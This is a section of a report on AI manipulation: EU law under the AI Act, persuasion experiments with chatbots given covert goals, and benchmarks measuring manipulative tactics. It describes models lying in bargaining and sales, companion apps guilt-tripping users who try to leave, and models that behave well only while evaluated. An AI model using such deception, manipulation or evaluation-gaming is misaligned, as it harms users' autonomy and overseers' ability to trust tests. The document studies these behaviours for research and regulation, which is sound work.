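Political influence fits the list of harms poorly. A chatbot that deceives someone about a candidate may change their vote without injuring them, distressing them or costing them money. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that profiling voters for political messages could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. The European Commission mentions wider harm to society, but mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals.

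### People who are easier to exploit

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or particular social or economic circumstances. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not the use of one of the three techniques or proof that the system impaired an informed decision, because these people may already be less able to protect themselves. The European Commission gives the example of an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Heavy debt or temporary unemployment can count as a vulnerability, but loneliness does not, since anyone can be lonely. A system that exploits a lonely adult would have to fall under Article 5(1)(a) instead.

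### Lawful persuasion

According to the European Commission, a system that persuades people is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves them free to evaluate it. It can appeal to emotions as well as reason. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and a language course that uses subliminal techniques is acceptable if its users know about them and freely agree. A system manipulates if it secretly detects shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The app that messages a lonely user at night is similar, though the ban would apply only if significant harm were likely.

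Some of the other suggested signs of persuasion are weaker. The European Commission expects persuasion to benefit both sides, but an honest advertisement can lead someone to buy a product they regret. It also treats compliance with other laws, such as data protection, as evidence that a system stays within lawful persuasion. This gives companies something definite to check, but a system can handle personal data correctly and still mislead people.

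### What evidence would a regulator need?

Much of the evidence needed is similar to what researchers already collect. The table lists the evidence that would be useful for each part of the definition except the first condition, which any chatbot on sale in the EU meets.

| What the regulator has to show | Useful evidence | Available before release? |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibited technique | Hidden instructions, training records, test conversations | Mostly |
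| A decision people would not otherwise have taken | A randomised comparison with a version that lacks the technique | Partly, with volunteers |
| Significant harm, or its likelihood | Risk assessments and studies of similar products, then complaints, financial losses and medical records | Only as a forecast |
| A causal link | Outcomes with and without the technique, and records of what the company could foresee | Partly |

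Tests for the technique are the easiest to run early, but they can miss it. One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that recognises when it is being evaluated and behaves well until the evaluation ends.

Nobody can observe what a particular user would otherwise have done. In the bookshop experiment, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot made a concealed sales pitch, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot was neutral. The difference suggests that the pitch changed the decision of at least a third of the people who chose a sponsored book after receiving it, but it doesn't show which people they were. The law requires only that distortion is likely, so this kind of group evidence may be enough.

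The causal link could be harder to establish. Gemini, for example, was not significantly more effective on public policy when Akbulut and colleagues told it to manipulate people. In such a case, a regulator could prove that a system used the tactics and that its users changed their minds, but still not prove that the tactics caused the change.

Psychological harm is the hardest kind to test for before release, because it may take months to build up and researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to a chatbot that they expect to cause serious harm. The European Commission does not hold a company responsible for harm from outside factors that it could not reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's personal life that lead to depression.

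### Is the threshold too high?

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the conditions set a high threshold and include "some highly subjective elements". For example, it doubts that authorities can easily judge whether a technique has influenced how a person forms values and opinions.

The European Commission says authorities should interpret the AI Act's bans narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines, which can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Consumer law and other EU rules can still apply to less serious manipulation.

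This is a reasonable defence of a high threshold, but it doesn't justify leaving the threshold vague. A company that could lose 7% of its turnover needs to know in advance what "significant" means, and it can't learn that from being told the word will be read narrowly. The definition will probably have to come from decided cases.

### A different test for the most powerful models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats manipulation as a risk from a model, even before anyone has shown that a specific product harmed someone. The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns only a few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Under the Code, these companies must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must keep assessing and reducing risks until every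 risk is acceptable.

The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Distorted beliefs can be enough, even if nobody acts on them. The definition includes persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, whereas Article 5 excludes lawful persuasion. A model that could shift the opinions of millions of voters would therefore be a clear concern under the Code, but might never meet the harm condition in Article 5.

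The Code also calls for better measurement than the ban does. Evaluations should use large enough samples, control for other explanations and account for differences between the test and real use. However, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that companies that do not sign still have duties under the Act to address these risks, and that since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

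### Enforcement and new laws

The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it have applied only since 2 August 2026. No fine or court ruling under Article 5(1)(a) appears to be public as of early December 2026.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list of bans, suggests that the definition may be hard to apply. Officials reviewed 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly taken from media coverage. They set aside about a fifth to check against all of Article 5, but some summaries contained too little information to decide whether a ban applied.

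In the review, the European Commission also concluded that Article 5(1)(a) and (b) did not cover apps that make fake sexual images of real people, because these apps can do serious harm but do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. The EU has since added separate bans on AI systems that produce such images without consent or generate child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with the same maximum fines as the ban on manipulation (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

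Companion chatbots are a harder case. The guidelines suggest that a companion could be illegal if it makes users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicide, but not if it is merely human-like and engaging. The European Commission plans to monitor companions before deciding whether the law needs to change. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre think tank, argues that existing EU regulation is insufficient. According to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026), California's SB 243 lets people sue companion chatbot companies without waiting for a regulator to act.

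In September 2026 the Commission proposed a different test for children in the EU KIDS Act bill. Chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). A regulator would assess whether the simulated relationship is likely to make a child dependent, without having to show that the chatbot used a manipulative technique or distorted the child's decisions. This test suits a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and invites them to come back, because each message may look harmless on its own.

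Companies would have to assess the risk before release, but dependency may take weeks or months to develop, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The bill would also stop chatbots from reusing what a child told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh points out that without this exception, a chatbot could not take into account that a child had talked about suicide the evening before.

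## Can conversation with an AI change what people believe and do?

In experiments, conversation with an AI can change what people believe and do. People change their minds more often after talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade them than after reading one-sided arguments, and chatbots have been more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations. However, most of the effect fades within months, and a chatbot that subtly promoted a position over eight weeks of ordinary use changed people's views very little.

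### Gemini against one-sided cards

To measure manipulation specifically, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions: one-sided cards, Gemini 3 Pro with only a covert goal, or Gemini with a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

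The cards had to be one-sided. If the control group had read balanced material, any effect of the chatbot might have come from hearing only one side.

On public policy, participants considered a real national question, such as whether local police in the US should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they split an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in pounds or rupees, between a steady fund and a riskier one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but often leaves people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

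A belief flip meant that someone who started on the opposite side from the model crossed the midpoint of the scale. For example, a participant might rate a policy at 40, talk to a model that favoured it, and finish at 75. People who already leaned the model's way, or started at exactly 50, couldn't flip, so the researchers looked for belief strengthening instead, which meant moving at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. A participant who started at 40 and talked to a model that opposed the policy would have to finish at 20 or below.

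Participants could move a slider without giving anything up, so they also had chances to act on their views. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra $1 on their chosen portfolio. In health, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, and the researchers debriefed everyone afterwards.

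### Reading the results

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of changing sides are the number of people who change divided by the number who don't. Suppose 20% of people who read the cards change sides, compared with 30% of people who talk to the AI. The odds are 20/80, or 0.25, for the cards and 30/70, or about 0.43, for the AI, so the odds ratio is 0.43 divided by 0.25, or about 1.7.

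An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the AI did as well as the cards. If 30% of people changed sides with the AI and 20% with the cards, the odds ratio would be about 1.7, but the share who changed sides would be only 1.5 times as large. The gap between these two figures can be much larger when the outcome is common.

The table shows the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts, and the odds ratios relative to the cards. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from the cards.

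| Outcome | Cards | AI, covert goal only | AI, told to manipulate | Odds ratio, goal only | Odds ratio, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83* | 2.10* |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39* | 1.46* |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25* | 1.34* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05* | 3.44* |
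| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53* | 4.76* |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38* | 1.52* |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42* |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73* | 1.04 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

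Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where well over half of the people who had favoured the other fund switched after talking to it. On policy, it changed opinions and led more people to sign petitions, but the increase in donations was small enough to be due to chance.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, singles out health as the subject on which the AI was least effective. That is partly because the health cards worked unusually well. They looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, whereas the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions. With manipulative instructions, Gemini strengthened the beliefs of 59% of participants in health and 49% in finance, while the cards did so for 58% in health and only 17% in finance.

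The model may also have been worse at the health task. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on health topics may have kept it close to its instructions.

Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in only five of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign, ask for advice or spend money. These comparisons don't show that AI is more persuasive in India, because they combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards, and each country had its own policy questions. They are still a good reason to test in more than one country.

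### Did the manipulative tactics work?

The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. There, instructing the chatbot to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions of the chatbot.

In finance and health, the instructions did significantly increase belief strengthening, and in health they also raised belief flips from 41% to 55%. It is unclear how many tactics these conversations contained, because the researchers had validated their model judge only on policy conversations. Manipulation may work better on health. But participants also rated the manipulative health chatbot higher on average for knowledge and helpfulness than the other version, so the instructions could have worked by making the conversation livelier.

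People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources of information such as the news. The team published these corrected results after finding an error in how it had filtered the data.

The correlations are exploratory, and the team did not adjust them for the number of tests it ran. Cause and effect could also be reversed, for instance if Gemini mostly appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

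The tactic counts are uncertain too. The model judge was right on about 95% of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of examples chosen to be difficult. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model simulating them, the share of replies with a tactic rose to 22.3% without manipulative instructions and 64.5% with them. Simulated users may therefore be a poor guide to how a chatbot treats real ones.

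Akbulut and colleagues study manipulation but call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". If a participant hears both a sound argument about police cameras and an appeal to fear in the same conversation, and then changes sides, the measure includes that change whichever of the two caused it.

One survey question helps to show whether the influence was hidden. The researchers asked participants whether the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. In the policy studies, the average answer was 3.6 out of 5 when Gemini had only the covert goal and 3.5 when it also had manipulative instructions, although it was told to win people over in both cases. On Susser and colleagues' account, both versions therefore probably manipulated many of these people, including some who heard only good arguments.

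### Political persuasion and the number of facts

Two large studies of political persuasion published in 2025 found that facts were important. Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Nature*, ran experiments in the US, Canada and Poland in which chatbots persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence, according to Akbulut and colleagues' summary. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *Science*, found that the amount of factual information in the replies mattered more than the model's size or whether it personalised its arguments.

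In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, Gausen gives figures for what is evidently the *Science* study. It had 77,000 participants, and the most advanced models produced shifts of 12 to 16 percentage points. Extra training could also make small, openly available models as persuasive as the most advanced ones.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders. The models and people argued for ten UK policies in text conversations with members of the public. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. The human persuaders included ordinary survey-takers, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of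 them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI models shifted agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, ordinary people by 4.7, canvassers by 6.9 and the debaters by 8.3. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. These effects look larger than some of DeepMind's partly because a neutral chat is an easier comparison than a set of one-sided cards.

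The researchers then let 43 of the debaters train against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they made about 54% more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

Limiting the length and speed of the models' replies had a much clearer effect. Their replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the trained debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to similar lengths and speeds, the models did no better than the debaters.

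Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from making more factual claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is strong evidence, but it can't prove that the claims were responsible, because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once.

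The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, explaining 75% of the variation. Participants could hardly tell when they were hearing false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

This makes the results hard to classify. A chatbot that openly argues for a policy with facts seems to be using rational persuasion, but rational persuasion requires honest evidence that the listener can examine. Few people could check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and some of the models were much less accurate than the human persuaders. A model could give people many false beliefs this way without using any of the eight tactics that DeepMind counted.

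Comparisons between AI and humans also depend on the format. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared conversations with a chatbot to a 30–60 second video of a human advocate, so both the format and the persuader differed. Hackenburg and colleagues kept the format the same, but they used text, which suits language models well. Their platform also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. Canvassers might be more persuasive when they talk to people in person.

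### From opinions to behaviour

An AI that changes opinions may not change behaviour to the same extent, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade people to give Save the Children some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

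Gemini did not significantly increase donations in DeepMind's policy studies. This may be consistent with the Claude result, because Gemini's task was to change opinions, while Claude asked for donations and explained what they would achieve.

Gausen describes a different kind of behaviour, revealing secrets. The study used games with 16,000 players who had a secret and an incentive not to share it with an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting them to reveal it.

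In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation study, the researchers gave people a new £1 after about four and a half months. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it people gave away.

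Two points is still a surprising amount to remain after one short conversation, and it suggests that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

### Does personalisation help?

The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues contrast the 2025 *Science* study, which found only small effects, with work by Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024), which found that AI messages written to suit someone's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of personalisation.

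The format could matter too. Matz's team used advertisements of 100 to 200 words, according to *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). A short advertisement has little room for facts and can't respond to the reader, so it may benefit more from a good profile of the reader. In a conversation, a model can adapt to what someone says even if it starts with no information about them.

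### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. In some conditions, the researchers gave the model a hidden incentive. Some incentives were harmful, such as making users dependent on the chatbot or getting them to give up personal data, and others were meant to benefit the user. They also varied whether the model had a profile of the person.

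Participants rated a related statement before and after five to ten exchanges. For the investing question, the statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasive quality, and found no correlation between the results and how far people's ratings had moved. Language models' direct predictions of the movement did better, with correlations of around 0.3 to 0.5, but some models consistently overestimated it and others underestimated it.

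This result fits DeepMind's finding that the number of manipulative tactics poorly predicts their effect, though it may partly reflect how Shen and colleagues measured change. They recorded the size of the change but ignored its direction, so someone who distrusted the advice and moved ten points away from it counted the same as someone who moved ten points towards it.

Shen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which chatbots with hidden objectives moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. As in DeepMind's policy conversations, giving the chatbots explicit psychological strategies added little to the effect of the objective alone.

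Users may be able to resist manipulation if they know it is happening. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a chat interface that points out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation and explains how they might affect the user. The 488 participants asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the explanations moved 78% less towards that objective than those who did not.

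The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop had a much weaker effect. They disclosed that a title was promoted, while DISARM also explained what the assistant was doing and why. But DISARM effectively told people not to trust the assistant, which they then rated less ethical and less reliable. The same warnings might make people ignore good advice, so it would be useful to test them on an honest assistant.

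### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure a conversation about the chosen subject took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to discuss the subject. They built a general-purpose assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid registered voters in three US states to use it.

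After four weeks, researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of an AI assistant. One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The rest used an unmodified assistant for eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

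The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also estimated how people would have voted on a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the estimated vote by 21 percentage points. The covert persuasion shifted it by about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

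The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings. Openings to discuss politics may be even rarer outside the experiment. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

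The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did receive the argument moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter. Conversations that mentioned basic income included a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Hiding the aim doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In a side experiment, paid participants discussed social media with the assistant. For some of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to present social media positively. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and most of the shift remained three weeks later. A covert aim can therefore work reasonably well if the user is already having a long conversation about the subject.

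A company that wanted more influence could have its assistant raise politics more often or argue harder, but users might notice. Even with these restrained instructions, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

However, a determined company could do things that Velez and colleagues did not, such as training a model to be more persuasive or steering it towards biased sources. The study covers one issue and one fairly cautious set of instructions, so it can't rule out larger effects from a different campaign.

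### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies could ethically try to cause serious harm, so DeepMind's participants risked a few dollars at most. People may be more careful with their pensions than with a $1 bonus, so the experiments may overstate the danger. They could also understate it, since someone in debt or distress may be easier to influence than a paid volunteer answering questions about imaginary funds. King says that the results do not necessarily predict real-world behaviour, and that DeepMind is exploring how to ethically study conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

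Even eight weeks is short compared with how long someone might use a companion chatbot. Gausen describes a month-long trial in which researchers varied how strongly a model encouraged its 3,500 users to treat it as a social partner. Over time, people enjoyed the conversations less but wanted more of them. They became most attached when this encouragement was moderate. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at the time but had no long-term psychological or social benefit.

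A study that only compares opinions before and after a chat would not detect this kind of attachment. It also could not show whether attached users become easier to persuade, one of the main worries about companion chatbots.

Effects on a whole society could be quite different from effects on individuals. In an election, rival campaigns might use equally persuasive chatbots, and the effects would largely cancel out. If only one side had access to the best models, even a small effect could decide a close result. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even with equal access, the companies that build the models would still have a lot of power, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

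If a chatbot persuaded millions of users, they might pass its arguments on to friends who had never used it. In an experiment that randomly assigns individuals, some of those friends could be in the control group, which would make the chatbot's effect look smaller than it was. Measuring this spread would mean comparing whole communities.

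## How often do AI models use manipulative tactics?

Published rates of manipulation by AI models range from less than one conversation in a thousand to more than half of all replies. Most of the difference comes from what researchers counted and the settings they studied.

Researchers measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics by choosing a list of tactics, creating situations in which the model could use them, labelling its responses, and calculating the percentage that contain a tactic. If 30 of a chatbot's 200 responses contain a guilt trip, the rate is 15%.

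Each step affects the rate. Adding flattery to the list of tactics would raise it, as would asking questions that invite flattery, and a stricter labeller would lower it. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per reply or per conversation. If those 200 replies came from 40 conversations, and no conversation had more than one guilt trip, the chatbot used guilt trips in 75% of its conversations.

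### An early benchmark

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that push users into things they did not intend to do. They put 660 prompts to each of 14 models, divided between six categories:

- **Brand bias:** favouring the developer's own products
- **User retention:** trying to create a sense of friendship
- **Sycophancy:** being even slightly dishonest to reinforce what the user believes
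- **Anthropomorphism:** answering as if the chatbot were a person
- **Sneaking:** changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it
- **Harmful generation:** producing dangerous content

The average rate of dark patterns was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, all of which are now old models. The prompts were meant to provoke dark patterns, so the 48% is not an estimate of how often people meet them in ordinary use. In one prompt, for example, a user who wants someone nice to talk to asks the chatbot to chat every day.

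### How reliable are model judges?

Kran and colleagues had three model judges label the same 9,240 responses. The headline figure of 48% comes from GPT-4o, and the other two judges gave lower rates.

| Judge | Average, all categories | User retention | Sneaking | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 77% | 79% | 13% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 73% | 66% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 49% | 49% | 4% |

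The judges mostly agreed on which models were better or worse. All three gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest rate and put GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B at or near the top. A model judge's ranking may therefore be more trustworthy than the rates it gives, although judges can also favour models from their own family. Gemini was more lenient towards Gemini models on brand bias than the other two judges were.

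To validate the judges, three human annotators labelled 1,680 of the responses. Each judge agreed with them 86% to 89% of the time, but raw agreement can be misleading when a tactic is rare. On sycophancy, Gemini agreed with the annotators 89% of the time but identified only 35% of the responses they had labelled sycophantic. The published figures imply that the annotators found sycophancy in about 8% of responses, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with them about 92% of the time.

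Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, then:

kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Perfect agreement scores 1, and a judge that always answers "no" scores 0. Gemini had a poor score of 0.27 on sycophancy. Over all six categories combined, the judges had respectable scores of 0.70 to 0.75.

A good kappa doesn't guarantee an accurate rate. The agreement figures imply that the human annotators found dark patterns in roughly 35% of the responses they checked. GPT-4o missed very few of these but also flagged many responses that the annotators did not, so by their standard its 48% rate is more than a third too high.

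### Does manipulation in one setting predict it in another?

Researchers can avoid model judges by building situations in which a computer can check the truth. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, did this with six models in six environments:

- **Bargaining:** two copies of a model split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each says the tokens are worth to it. Overstating the value by more than 10% counts as a lie.
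- **Debate:** the model argues for a false claim, and the score depends on whether a panel of AI jurors moves towards it.
- **Village Commons:** six agents pay into a shared pool, and the score is the share of its tokens that the model keeps back.
- **Sales:** the model answers a buyer's five factual questions about a product, which may have known defects.
- **Committee:** the model has a secret tie to one of four candidates, and the score is how much it inflates that candidate's ratings.
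- **Inbox Triage:** the model sorts a manager's 20 emails, with hidden instructions that discourage it from passing on certain topics, such as billing complaints.

In one sales conversation, a buyer asked about the mileage of a used car, and the model gave it as 90,000 km when the record listed 150,000 km. A program can mark that answer false without a definition of manipulation.

In each environment, Zaman and colleagues varied the instructions (from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission), the reward, and how useful manipulation would be. This produced 13,590 scored scenarios.

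The instructions alone could change a rate enormously. The table shows how often each model lied in Bargaining.

| Model | Manipulation banned | No special instruction | Manipulation permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 6% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 38% | 47% |

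The middle column shows large differences between the six models, though a company that bans manipulation in its instructions might conclude from the first column that all six are equally honest.

Zaman and colleagues mainly asked whether a model that manipulates a lot in one environment also does so in the others. They ranked the models in each of the first five environments by their scores with manipulation permitted, then compared the rankings in pairs. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The ten correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.52 and averaged 0.055, and four were negative. The model with the highest score in Debate had the lowest in Sales.

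A single test can be misleading. Llama told the fewest lies of any model in Bargaining, averaged over all conditions. But in Inbox Triage, when it had permission to manipulate, it mishandled emails on the discouraged topic 72 percentage points more often than other emails, the largest gap of any model. The gap was still 20 points when it was instructed not to let the topic affect its decisions.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the average correlation of 0.055. First, with only six models, a single correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so each of the ten pairs is weak evidence alone. The average is better evidence, and it counts against a strong general tendency to manipulate, but a weak one could still exist. Second, the environments measure different things. The Debate score depends on whether the jurors changed their minds, which is closer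 to efficacy than propensity, and holding back tokens in Village Commons is selfish but not obviously manipulative. These differences may explain some of the disagreement between the rankings.

*CogManip* (2026) had an AI judge score 13 models on 15 manipulative strategies in 1,000 scenarios and added up the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest. All four rank highly for general ability, which suggests that more capable models may be more manipulative, but GPT-5.4, the second most capable model, was not among them. The totals also can't show whether the same models scored highest in each kind of scenario, which is a problem for any benchmark that gives each model one overall score.

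The most important influence on manipulation also differed between environments. In Sales, it was product quality, since an honest seller of a good product has little to hide. In Bargaining, it was the penalty for lying. When the penalty was larger than anything a model could gain by lying, five of the six models almost stopped lying, while Llama barely changed.

Zaman and colleagues propose that whether a model misstates facts depends mostly on how much it needs to, whereas instructions and rewards matter more when it misrepresents what it will do or acts against someone's interests. They correctly predicted that Inbox Triage would fit the second half of this pattern. The evidence is still thin, because it covers only six environments and the difference between the two kinds of behaviour was not statistically significant (p = 0.106).

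They also did not test whether the models detected that they were in an experiment. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a low benchmark rate might not hold in a product.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two people coded the replies with very high agreement.

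| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included implying that the companion would suffer, hinting that the user would miss out on something, and writing as if the companion were physically holding the user back.

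In the first five apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to a goodbye used a manipulative tactic. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. But in three sets of real conversations, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a goodbye. If the 37.4% rate applied to all of those, about 4% to 9% of conversations would include one of these tactics. The share could be higher among heavy users, who say goodbye more often.

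De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast with Flourish shows that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. This is plausible, because the other five apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising and benefit when people stay longer. But the comparison relies on a single app. On three of the platforms, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. A character written as a possessive boyfriend may beg someone not to go because its creator designed it that way, which would make the company less directly responsible.

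In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Every tactic kept them talking longer than a polite farewell did. People stayed for another 16 seconds on average after the polite farewell, and for 98 seconds after the message "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Enjoyment did not explain the increase. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while with other tactics people often wrote back because they were angry. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

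### Rare patterns in real conversations

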